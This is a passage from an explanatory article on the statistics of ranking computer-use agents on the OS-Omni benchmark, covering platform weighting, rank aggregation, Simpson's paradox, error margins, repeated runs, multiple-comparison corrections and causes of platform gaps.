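$$\frac{3}{84} - \frac{4}{336} = \frac{8}{336} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}$$

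Claude's lead amounts to exactly two cross-device tasks. If it had solved eight cross-device tasks instead of ten, the two models would have tied. This doesn't show whether a lead that small could be luck.

The two models tie when the cross-device group gets 1/19 of the weight (about 5.3%) and the platforms share the rest equally. The pooled average gives the group 4%, and the balanced average gives it 14.3%. Someone who expects at least one task in ten to involve moving work between a phone and a computer has a reason to prefer Claude. But all 12 cross-device workflows follow much the same pattern. The agent edits or builds a file in an Android notes app, moves it to the desktop, creates a LibreOffice document there and sends results back to the phone. A balanced average gives this one kind of job as much weight as all 48 Windows tasks, which is hard to justify for a general ranking.

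The balanced average also depends on how evaluators define the groups. If they leave out the cross-device workflows and sort the six platforms into desktop, mobile and web, the web counts for a third of the average instead of a sixth. GPT-6 Astra solved eight more web tasks than Claude, so its lead grows from 1.4 points to 3.9 (70.5% against 66.6%). Both groupings are reasonable and weight their groups equally, so evaluators could pick the one that favours a particular agent unless they choose the groups and weights before seeing the results. They should therefore make that choice in advance.

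### Reweighting by usage

The traffic shares that Shen and colleagues quote for Windows, macOS and Linux (60.8%, 14.76% and 3.16%) add up to 78.72%, so evaluators have to divide each by 0.7872 to make the weights sum to one. The rescaled weights are 77.2% for Windows, 18.8% for macOS and 4.0% for Linux. For Gemini 4 Argon, the desktop average becomes

$$0.772 \times 58.3 + 0.188 \times 39.6 + 0.040 \times 95.8 \approx 56.3\%$$

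With equal weights, Gemini's score was 64.6%. It drops because the weight of Linux, Gemini's best platform, falls from a third to a twenty-fifth. The same thing happens to the other five models in the table.

| Model | Desktop average, equal weights | Desktop average, traffic weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.4% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.6% | 56.3% |
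| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 27.8% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 18.9% |

The top four keep their order, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 swap places. GLM-5.3 solved 33 Linux tasks and three Windows tasks, while Kimi K3 solved 24 Linux tasks and ten Windows tasks. A buyer with ordinary office computers would complete about twice as many tasks with Kimi K3, even though GLM-5.3 ranks higher on both the pooled and the balanced average.

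Rescaling assumes that the missing 21% of traffic splits among the three systems like the rest. ChromeOS accounts for 1.62 points of it. If all the remainder were macOS, Gemini's average would drop to about 53%, but the order would still be GPT-6 Astra, Claude, Gemini. Trying an extreme alternative like this is a quick way to check whether uncertain weights matter.

Weighting by traffic has the opposite effect on phones, where Android accounts for 67.46% of use and iOS for 32.27%. All three leading models do much better on Android, so their mobile averages rise. Gemini's goes from 42.7% to 51.2%, GPT-6 Astra's from 55.2% to 62.9% and Claude's from 61.5% to 68.4%.

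With these weights, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude by 2.6 points on desktops, and Claude leads by 5.5 points on phones. Claude therefore has the higher expected success rate for a buyer who does more than about 32% of their tasks on a phone and the rest on a desktop. The buyer can choose between the two without an exact forecast of usage, as long as they know whether phones account for more or less than that share. Evaluators can calculate a similar break-even point for any two agents that each lead in some groups, and it is often more useful to a buyer than an average with guessed weights.

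### Adding up places instead of rates

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, object to ranking systems by their average score. In language benchmarks that combine several metrics, a metric with a wide numerical range can dominate the mean. They instead rank the systems on each task and then combine the rankings. Ideally, they would use the Kemeny consensus, the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the separate rankings. Because this is slow to compute for many systems, they use the Borda count, which adds up each system's places and ranks the lowest total first.

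In OS-Omni's seven groups, GPT-6 Astra ranks first twice and second five times, so its ranks add up to 12. Claude ranks first four times, second once and third twice, which also adds up to 12. Gemini's ranks add up to 18. GPT-6 Astra and Claude therefore tie under the Borda count, in which the lowest total wins. Without Gemini, Claude would win with 10 to GPT-6 Astra's 11, because it beats GPT-6 Astra in four of the seven groups. The comparison between two agents can thus depend on whether evaluators also tested a third.

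Ranking by place also ignores the size of each lead. GPT-6 Astra's eight-task lead on the web counts no more than Claude's two-task lead on Android. Claude loses an extra place on the web because Gemini also beat it there.

Averaging success rates seems the better choice when a suite scores every group the same way, because the rates all run from 0 to 100% and the problem of different scales mostly disappears. Combining ranks makes more sense when the groups have different kinds of score, such as step accuracy from recordings on one platform and live success on another. An average of those two numbers would have no clear meaning, but evaluators can still rank the agents on each.

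### Simpson's paradox

One agent can score higher than another on every platform and still have a lower pooled average. In this invented example, each agent attempts 100 tasks.

| | Linux | iOS | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Agent B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Agent A leads by 5 points on Linux and by 10 on iOS, but trails by 24 overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a conflict between comparing two candidates in aggregate and comparing them case by case.

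The cause is the mix of tasks. Four fifths of A's tasks were on iOS, where both agents usually fail, and four fifths of B's were on Linux, where both usually succeed. The formula that splits a change in the total into two parts also works for the difference between two agents. Going from A to B, the change in mix adds

$$(0.8 - 0.2) \times 90 + (0.2 - 0.8) \times 40 = 30 \text{ points}$$

and the difference in performance within the groups subtracts

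$$0.8 \times (90 - 85) + 0.2 \times (40 - 30) = 6 \text{ points}$$

which leaves B ahead by 24. If both agents get the same weights, the paradox disappears. With equal weights, A scores 65% and B scores 57.5%.

The paradox cannot occur when both agents attempt identical tasks. Each group then has the same weight $w_g$ for both, and the difference between their pooled averages is

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_g w_g \,(s_{A,g} - s_{B,g})$$

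If A is better in every group, every term in the sum is positive, and so is the total. The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 has a different cause. Both models attempted the same 300 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra leads in three groups and Claude in four, so which one scores higher overall depends on how the groups are weighted.

Simpson's paradox can occur when agents attempt different subsets of a suite. Crashed runs can create such differences even if evaluators start with identical tasks. Shen and colleagues count these runs separately from failures, which is fair to the agent but reduces the number of tasks behind its score. Suppose a faulty simulator had ruined 24 of Claude's iOS runs, half the total, and Claude would otherwise have succeeded in ten of them. Excluding those runs would raise its pooled average to 190 out of 276, or 68.8%, and put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra because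 its score would include fewer hard tasks. Counting them as failures would lower the average to 63.3%. Evaluators can avoid both errors by repeating crashed runs until every task has a valid result. If that isn't possible, they can compare the agents only on tasks for which both have valid results.

Published scores can also come from different versions of a benchmark. In XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025), the maintainers of OSWorld complained that testers used their own environments and sometimes modified tasks to get higher scores. The problem has continued with OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of long desktop tasks that gives partial credit. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. For a fair comparison, OpenAI also lists Claude Opus 5's score on the same subset, 70.2%.

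Other rankings mix the versions. The tracking site Steel lists scores from the offline subset and the full benchmark together. Claude Fable 5.1 is at the top with 77.9%, from a run in which Anthropic had modified tasks and grading. The site warns readers about this. It also lists GPT-5.6 Sol with 65.7% on the offline subset and 62.6% from its original launch. Other settings may have differed too, but this 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2.4 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the offline subset.

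The paradox is even more likely in records of ordinary use, because users decide which agent gets which tasks. If programmers on Linux prefer one agent and iPhone owners prefer another, the first will probably have a higher overall success rate whether or not it is better.

Using the same platform weights for both agents helps, but it can't fully correct for the agents having run different tasks. A's 20 Linux tasks may have been easier than B's 80, in which case even the separate Linux rates are misleading. Splitting those rates by app or task length might reverse the result again. The only way to rule this out is to run both agents on the same tasks.

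### The case for a single number

OS-Omni's table has 63 success rates, seven for each of nine models, and most readers want to know which model to use. A single score for each model lets them compare the models quickly, and it is based on more tasks than any group rate. If evaluators choose the formula in advance, a single score also limits selective reporting. With only the group rates, the developers of three models could each advertise a first place, because GPT-6 Astra leads on Windows and the web, Claude Opus 5.5 on macOS, iOS, Android and the cross-device workflows, and Gemini 4 Argon on Linux.

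There is also evidence that changing the weights often has little effect on rankings. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories and ranked the models twice, once with every task weighted equally and once with every category weighted equally. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean identical orders.

Some of OS-Omni's rankings are even more robust. GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini each beat the other six models in all seven groups, so no choice of weights could put any of those six ahead of them. Gemini beats GPT-6 Astra only on Linux, by three tasks. It trails by at least three tasks on every other platform and by one in the small cross-device group, so it can overtake GPT-6 Astra only if Linux gets more than half of the total weight. Most buyers therefore don't need exact usage figures to choose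 between those two.

But a high correlation between rankings says little about the top places, which are often what readers care about. For n models, the usual rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model i's places in the two rankings. OS-Omni's pooled and balanced rankings of nine models differ only in the order of the first two. That gives a correlation of 1 − 12/720, or 0.983, almost as high as in GENEB, even though the two rankings have different winners. The large gaps between strong and weak models keep the correlation high whatever happens among the leaders.

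A stable overall ranking can also hide the best model for a particular job. Ledneva and colleagues found that rankings varied sharply between categories, and they recommend choosing a model by its results in the relevant category. Enformer, for example, had a moderate overall rank but came first in three of the 13 categories. Similarly, Gemini ranks third overall in OS-Omni but would be a sensible choice for someone who works only on Linux.

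Evaluators can meet both needs by publishing one headline number, its formula, and the number of tasks attempted and completed in each group. Shen and colleagues do most of this by reporting both averages alongside the group rates and sizes.

A full table of group rates doesn't explain why runs failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) examined 150 runs that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them, the checker had wrongly rejected the agent's work, and in another seven the task was broken. Among the genuine failures, poor planning and failure to verify results were more common than errors in carrying out actions, such as clicking in the wrong place.

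## Telling a real gap from noise

In OS-Omni, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20 of the 48 iOS tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 16. GPT-6 Astra could have come out ahead on another 48 tasks of the same kind, or on another run of the same tasks. Before evaluators look for the cause of a gap, they need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### The margin of error for one group

The usual approach treats a group's tasks as a random sample of all the similar tasks that evaluators could have written. If an agent completes a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error, a measure of how far the measured rate typically falls from the true one, is

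$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it next to every score. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. For Claude's 20 iOS tasks,

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.417 \times 0.583}{48}} \approx 0.14$$

so the measured 41.7% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 56%.

The squared standard error of a difference between two separate groups is the sum of the groups' squared standard errors. Claude's lead of 8.3 points over GPT-6 Astra on iOS has a margin of error of 19 points, so it is weak evidence that Claude is better there. Gemini 4 Argon solved 46 Linux tasks and 9 iOS tasks, a gap of 77 points with a margin of error of 12. The choice of tasks may have changed the size of that gap somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have created it.

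The formula works badly for small groups and for rates near 0% or 100%. It puts the upper limit for Gemini's Linux rate at 101.5%, and it gives Qwen 3.8 9B, which solved none of the 48 iOS tasks, a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval:

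$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This gives 86% to 99% for Gemini on Linux and 0% to 7% for Qwen on iOS. For Claude on iOS it gives 29% to 56%, almost the same range as the simpler formula gives.

### Ten successes against seven

With only 12 tasks, evaluators can calculate the probabilities exactly. Claude solved ten of the cross-device workflows and GPT-6 Astra seven, or 17 successes in 24 attempts. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance would divide 17 successes this unevenly between two equally good agents. The probability that one particular agent gets k of them is

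$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{12}{k}\binom{12}{17-k}}{\binom{24}{17}}$$

For k = 10, 11 and 12, this comes to 15.1%, 3.2% and 0.2%, a total of 18.5%. The other agent was equally likely to come out ahead, so a gap of three or more tasks would appear 37% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues find Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian calculation. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that Claude is truly better at such workflows is about 90%. A buyer choosing one of the models for this work therefore has some reason to choose Claude, but an evaluator shouldn't report its lead as established.

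### Tasks that succeed or fail together

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. But if an agent can't operate an app's date picker, it may fail every task in that app that needs a date. The tasks are then clustered, and six failures in one app are weaker evidence about the platform than six failures in six apps.

Let v be the variance of a single result, m the number of tasks per app, and r the correlation between results in the same app. Each task then has a covariance of rv with m − 1 others, so the variance of the group's success rate is

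$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[nv + n(m-1)rv\big] = \frac{v}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)r\big]$$

With eight apps of six tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor in brackets is 2. The 48 tasks then carry as much information as 24 independent ones, and the margin for Claude's iOS rate would grow from 14 to 20 points. Spreading the 48 tasks across 24 apps, two in each, would lower the factor to 1.2 and make them equivalent to 40 independent tasks.

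Evaluators don't need to know r to correct for this. Miller's clustered standard error is equivalent to adding up each app's deviations from the overall rate before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here c runs over the apps, $s_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\bar s$ is the group's success rate. On a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, Miller found that this correction raised the standard error for Anthropic's models from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That implies a correlation of nearly 0.3 between versions of the same problem, so 0.2 is a reasonable guess for tasks that share an app.

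Clustered standard errors need many clusters to be accurate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they still gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked well. Eight apps are few enough for this to matter. If the same apps appear on two platforms, however, an unusually hard app lowers the success rate on both, so some of its effect cancels out in the gap between the two rates.

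### What more runs can and cannot fix

An agent may also get different results when it repeats the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in online business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Results varied most on long tasks with several applications, where an early difference has more time to grow.

When an agent repeats a whole suite, many of the changes in individual task outcomes cancel out. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini attempted 278 browser tasks twice. Its pass rate stayed within 1.1 points of its 85.4% average, but about 25 tasks changed outcome. In smaller groups of tasks, less cancels out and the pass rate varies more. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times on 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of the same agent differed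 by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points, and would be about 4.8 points with 48 similar tasks.

If each of n tasks has its own probability of success $p_i$ and the agent attempts each task K times, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from differences between tasks, and the second from differences between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

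Which sources of variation matter depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, proposes statistical models that separate them. The agency's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Variation between runs is the only source of uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, while estimates of generalized accuracy also vary with the questions evaluators pick.

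The table gives the 95% margins for a group of 48 tasks, assuming their success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as Miller does in an example.

| Runs per task | Margin for these 48 tasks | Margin for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 points | 14.1 points |
| 2 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.2 |

Running 96 tasks once would also give a general margin of 10.0 points and take half as many runs as attempting 48 tasks four times. But someone has to write and check the extra tasks, while repeated runs need only computing time.

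Evaluators can run each task a second time to estimate how much additional runs would help. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance between runs. Half the share of tasks that change outcome therefore estimates that variance. For GPT-5.4 mini, it is 0.045 out of a total variance of about 0.125, so even unlimited runs would reduce the general margin by only about a fifth. Additional runs help more when agents are less consistent. On a set of scientific prediction tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 53.9% of the variance in scores to repeated runs of the same configuration, more than to all the differences between configurations.

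A common mistake is to count every run as a new task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points. Underestimated standard errors seem widespread. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

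More runs also can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. If the iOS tasks happen to include too many date pickers, repeating them only gives a more precise measure of performance on that mix.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied between runs when they set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero. One agent's average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting, so trying to remove the randomness this way can amount to testing a different agent. Miller advises against it for this reason.

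### Chance makes the worst group look worse

Noise also tends to make the worst-group score too low and the spread too large. Each group's rate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of several rates is probably too low by chance.

Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 60% on each of six platforms, with 48 independent tasks on each. The standard error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{48}} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

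Each measured rate is then roughly 60% plus σ times a standard normal random number $Z_g$, and the spread is σ times the gap between the largest and smallest of the six numbers. The largest number falls below x only if all G of them do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^G$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its expected value is therefore

$$\text{E}[\max Z] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, G\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{G-1}\,dx$$

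where φ is the normal density. For G = 6 this is 1.27. The smallest number is on average equally far below zero, so the expected spread is 2 × 1.27 × 7.1, or about 18 points, for an agent that is equally good everywhere.

| Groups, each with 48 tasks and a true rate of 60% | Expected worst-group score | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 8 points |
| 6 | 51% | 18 |
| 10 | 49% | 22 |
| 20 | 47% | 26 |

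An agent's worst-group score will therefore usually drop when evaluators split the same results more finely, even if the agent has no weak spot.

To check a reported spread, evaluators can simulate an agent without any real differences between platforms:

1. Set the true rate on every platform to the agent's overall rate.
2. For each platform, draw a number of successes from the binomial distribution, using that platform's number of tasks.
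3. Record the difference between the highest and lowest simulated rates.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the simulated spread is at least as large as the reported one.

Claude solved 66.0% of the tasks in OS-Omni, and its success rates across the six platforms had a spread of 43.8 points. If an agent with the same overall success rate were equally good on every platform, its spread would exceed about 28 points only 5% of the time, so at least some of Claude's differences between platforms are real. Qwen 3.8 27B solved three iOS tasks, one macOS task and none on the other four platforms. A spread that large would appear by chance about 16% of the time, so these results don't show that Qwen is better on iOS.

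When tasks are clustered by app, the second step changes. Evaluators first draw a success rate for each app from a beta distribution with parameters $p(1-r)/r$ and $(1-p)(1-r)/r$, where p is the overall rate and r is the within-app correlation. They then use that rate to draw the results of the app's tasks. With eight apps of six tasks on each platform and a correlation of 0.2, the 5% threshold for Claude would rise from 28 to about 39 points. Claude's spread would still exceed the threshold, but only slightly.

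The simulation tests whether there are any real differences but doesn't correct the worst-group score. One way to correct it is to split the tasks in half, then use one half to identify the worst platform and the other to measure its rate. Rerunning the same tasks isn't enough, because a platform that got unusually hard tasks would still have them. The correction matters most when several platforms have similar rates. If one is far below the rest, it will usually come last regardless of chance variation.

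### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Comparing two agents task by task removes noise, as it does for two interfaces. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired outcomes, counts only the tasks that exactly one agent solved. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is as likely to have been solved by one as by the other.

The same test applies to one agent before and after a change to the interface. In the invented example, the agent lost 18 tasks and gained 6, and 24 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 2.3% of the time. If it had lost 12 and gained none, the probability would be 0.05%.

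OS-Omni's success rates don't show which tasks each model solved, but they limit how much the models' solved tasks could overlap. On iOS, the best case for Claude is that it solved all 16 of the tasks GPT-6 Astra solved, plus four more. Even then, the probability of a split that uneven arising by chance would be 12.5%. A lead of fewer than six tasks can never bring this probability below the usual 5% threshold. On the cross-device workflows, the probability is between 25% and 45%, depending on the overlap.

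GPT-6 Astra's lead of eight web tasks over Claude may or may not be statistically significant. The p-value is between 0.008 and 0.12, depending on how many web tasks Claude solved that GPT-6 Astra failed. It is below 0.05 only if there were at most two such tasks. Publishing both models' results on each task would settle this without further runs.

With several runs per task, evaluators can compare the number of successes on each task using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each change. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used both this test and McNemar's test on OSWorld. For McNemar's test, they counted a task as solved only if all three runs succeeded. When they replaced two of the three runs with runs on a cosmetically altered desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost a net 20 tasks, a statistically significant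 drop. GPT-5 lost a net 10, which was not significant on either test.

Pairing works best together with repeated runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that, on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the 5% significance threshold in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and so does averaging over many answers. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

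For results without task-level data, Wang also offers the rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference in a paired comparison is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, Claude's 2.4-point lead on OS-Omni's balanced average has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could easily be luck. The 12 cross-device tasks make up only 4% of the suite but account for almost a third of that average's variance.

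### Correcting for many comparisons

A 5% threshold gives about one false alarm in every 20 comparisons when there are no real differences. OS-Omni's nine models form 36 pairs, so comparing every pair in all seven groups takes 252 tests. If all the models were equally good, about 13 of these tests would look significant by chance.

Holm's method limits the risk of even one false alarm. Evaluators sort the m probabilities from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

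The correction changes the conclusion about OS-Omni's two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude. With seven groups, the smallest probability has to be below 0.05/7, or 0.71%, but the lowest possible probability for GPT-6 Astra's web lead is 0.78%. None of the seven leads between the two models passes, however much their solved tasks overlap. Evaluators who had planned to test only the web would not need the correction, but they would have to show that they chose it before seeing the results.

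### How many tasks are enough

Evaluators can calculate the necessary number of tasks before they write any. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two separate groups at the 5% threshold, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[s_A(1-s_A) + s_B(1-s_B)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

tasks. For a 10-point gap near 50%, this comes to about 390. OS-Omni's 48 tasks per platform are enough to detect gaps of about 28 points. At the more than nine hours that each OS-Omni task took to write and check, 390 tasks on each of six platforms would take more than 21,000 hours. With a within-app correlation of 0.2 and six tasks per app, evaluators would need twice as many tasks.

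Repeated runs reduce the number. Miller extends the formula to paired comparisons with K runs per task:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance between tasks of the difference in the agents' success probabilities, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances between runs. The table assumes independent tasks with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two agents' probabilities. These assumptions make $\omega^2$ equal to 1/12. (Miller's own example uses 1/9, apparently because of an arithmetic error.)

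| Tasks needed to detect a 10-point gap | 1 run per task | 4 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on two platforms, with different tasks | 390 | 200 | 160 |
| Two agents on the same tasks | 330 | 130 | 90 |

A suite can therefore be large enough to compare two agents on iOS but too small to compare iOS with Linux for one agent.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

When more tasks are too expensive, evaluators can use the results from other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. The simplest version pulls each group's measured rate towards the overall average:

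$$\hat s_g = \lambda_g\, s_g + (1-\lambda_g)\,\bar s, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + \text{SE}_g^2}$$

Here t is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. A group with many tasks has a small standard error, so its estimate stays close to its measured rate. A small group's estimate moves further from its measured rate, especially if the groups seem similar. These estimates are biased, but they can still be closer to the truth on average than the measured rates. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and the reduction in variance can be larger than the squared bias.

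More elaborate methods use the labels of each group. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), Herlihy, Truong and colleagues worked with medical records of 5,000 patients, only six of whom were Hispanic women over 80. They fitted a regression that predicts each group's result from its separate attributes and their combinations:

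$$\mu_a = \theta_0 + \theta \cdot \phi^a$$

The vector $\phi^a$ lists the attributes and combinations of attributes that describe group a, and θ contains their effects. A penalty keeps the effects small unless the data support larger ones. For GUI agents, the estimate for email on iOS could draw on other iOS apps and on email on other platforms. Herlihy and colleagues report that the method was considerably more accurate than separate group averages, especially for small groups, including some with fewer than 25 observations.

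*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar structure but chooses how strongly to pull the estimates by minimising an estimate of the error computed from the data. It needs only the group averages, the group sizes and an estimate of the variance, so evaluators could apply it to published tables. It can also use results from other organisations that test the same model on their own data. With this extra information, its average error on a typical census dataset was half that of plain group averages, although it did worse in two of the 50 states and territories. On 20 speech-recognition datasets, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Most of the benefit came from the overall average and the separate attributes, and combinations of attributes added little.

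These reductions are averages over many groups, and the estimate for a truly weak platform can get worse. Claude's six platform rates suggest a t of about 15 points. With 48 tasks, the simple formula would move its iOS rate only from 41.7% to about 46%. But if iOS had just six tasks, as a less common platform might when tasks are allocated by usage, the same measured rate would become about 57%. That would erase more than half of iOS's distance from the 66% average, even though the main reason to split the suite is to find such weaknesses. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and that readers should also look at the confidence intervals.

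It also helps to check whether borrowing information across groups improves predictions. In *Model-based metrics*, an earlier method for medical prediction models, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use held-out data to compare their statistical model with a simple one fitted to each group separately. If the separate models predict better and revising the statistical model doesn't help, they use the plain group estimates. Evaluators of GUI agents could do the same with held-out tasks, and publish the unadjusted counts in either case.

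## Finding out what caused a gap

In OS-Omni, Gemini 4 Argon's 77-point gap between Linux and iOS and Claude Opus 5.5's 44-point gap are both far larger than chance would produce. Both models may be bad at operating iPhones, but the iOS tasks could also be harder, involve different apps, run in a less convenient harness, or have a checker that rejects correct work. If the weakness is real, it could come from a lack of iOS training data or from something about iOS that more data wouldn't fix. The training explanation is the hardest for outsiders to test, so it makes sense to leave it for last.

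### Harder tasks

The simplest check is to give people the same tasks. Shen and colleagues used testers who had basic software skills and had never seen the tasks. The table shows how far each leading model scored above or below the testers.

| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | +10.8 points | +15.0 | +21.2 |
| Android | 72.6% | +8.7 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
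| Web | 76.9% | −6.1 | +10.6 | +4.4 |
| Windows | 78.4% | −15.9 | −11.7 | −20.1 |
| macOS | 79.8% | −25.6 | −29.8 | −40.2 |
| iOS | 75.2% | −33.5 | −41.9 | −56.4 |

All three models beat people on Linux. The best model trails people by 33.5 points on iOS and by 25.6 on macOS, where people did best. People did about as well on iOS as on Linux, which suggests that the iOS tasks were not much harder in general.

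The human scores are not very precise. With one attempt at each of 48 tasks, the difference between two platforms would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The published rates don't match whole numbers of tasks out of 48, so they are probably averages over several attempts, which would reduce the margin only partly. The scores make a 40-point difference in difficulty implausible, but not a 10-point one. Testers may also know some systems better than others. Few people use Linux every day, so unfamiliarity could have lowered the human score on Linux and made the agents look better by comparison.

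A more serious problem is that people and agents find different things hard. According to Shen and colleagues, people handle pop-up dialogs and small interface changes well but are slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can do data entry efficiently but struggle with crowded layouts, long sequences and edits that need an explicit save. Two sets of tasks that are equally hard for people can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for agents.

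Task length is one possible cause of a gap. People needed 45.6 steps per task on Android and 89.4 on macOS, yet did slightly better on macOS. If Claude had the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every step, its 81.3% success rate on Android would imply a risk of about 0.45% per step, and it would complete 67% of the macOS tasks. It completed 54.2%, so on these assumptions task length explains more than half of the 27-point gap. This estimate is rough because agents don't take the same steps as people. Evaluators could get a better one by comparing success rates on tasks of similar length.

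People use the device directly, while the agent gets one screenshot per step and acts through the harness. A high human score therefore shows that a person can do the task, but not that the agent's controls work equally well on every platform.

Results from other agents also help explain a gap, including results from the untuned models used as controls for held-out splits. In OS-Omni, Qwen 3.8 Max solved 15 of the 48 Android tasks and three of the 48 Linux tasks, so the Linux tasks are not easier for every agent.

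### A different mix of apps

OS-Omni's platforms also differ in their apps. The apps that Shen and colleagues built appear in 27 of the 48 iOS tasks but in only two Linux tasks, both of which combine OpenShop with Thunderbird's calendar. No Linux task uses the browser-only apps, because every task that uses them counts as a web task.

Agents do much better on Android and the web than on iOS, even though more Android and web tasks use custom apps. This is evidence against custom apps as the cause of the low iOS scores. Gemini's published totals also imply a gap of at least 53 points between Linux and iOS on tasks without a custom app. Gemini solved 46 tasks on Linux, so it must have solved at least 44 of the 46 Linux tasks that don't use a custom app, or 96%. It solved nine tasks on iOS, so it solved at most nine of the 21 iOS tasks that don't use one, or 43%. Claude's totals don't settle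 the question, because it could have solved anywhere from none to 20 of those 21 iOS tasks.

If evaluators have results for each type of app, they can remove the effect of differing task mixes by standardisation, which means calculating each platform's rate as if all platforms had the same mix of tasks. In this invented example, an agent is equally good on two systems.

| | Office tasks | Email tasks | Raw rate | Rate with half of each |
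|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 of 75 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 70% | 60% |
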